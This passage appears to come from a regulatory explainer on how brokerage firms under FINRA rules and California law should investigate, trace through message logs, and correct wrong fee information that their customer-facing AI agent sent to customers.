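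The duty to investigate is less definite. Firms must follow up on what their surveillance of correspondence finds and record what they did about significant regulatory problems. FINRA explicitly requires a prompt internal investigation of trades that may involve insider dealing, and sets deadlines for some firms to report the results, but it sets no comparable timetable for investigating a wrong message to customers. A firm could set its own, such as one hour to decide whether an error is repeating.

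To find other affected customers, a firm needs the messages it sent. Brokers must keep their correspondence, and for retail communications they must record the dates of first and last use. The prompt and model logs that FINRA recommends would help the firm establish when the error began. Because an agent rewords its answers, a search for one sentence will miss some of the wrong ones. Suppose the agent sent 2,000 replies about account transfers and a search finds 120 with the wrong fee. Staff then read 100 of the other 1,880 and find three more. At that rate, about 53 probably remain among the 1,780 still unread, and the firm should widen its search.

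**Correcting errors.** Neither the FINRA rules on communications and supervision nor the California law expressly requires a firm to write to everyone it has misled. But the California law leaves duties under other laws in force, so a firm that connects a customer to a person in 15 minutes can still be liable for what its AI agent told her. Under the negligence test in the Air Canada case, a firm that knows about an error and lets customers keep relying on it would probably struggle to show that it took reasonable care. What a firm must do to correct an error will vary with the jurisdiction and the harm.

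A customer who learns the true fee before she moves her account can still avoid the loss, so she has much less to claim if the correction prompts her to complain. A correction may also alarm people who had not noticed a problem, but the firm can reduce unnecessary alarm by writing only to the people its search identifies, starting with those whose transfers are due soonest.

A correction that a broker sends to more than 25 customers would itself be a retail communication. If it promotes nothing, FINRA's current rule does not require a principal to approve it first. The firm should have a person approve it anyway, because a mistake in the correction would reach every customer the agent had already misled.
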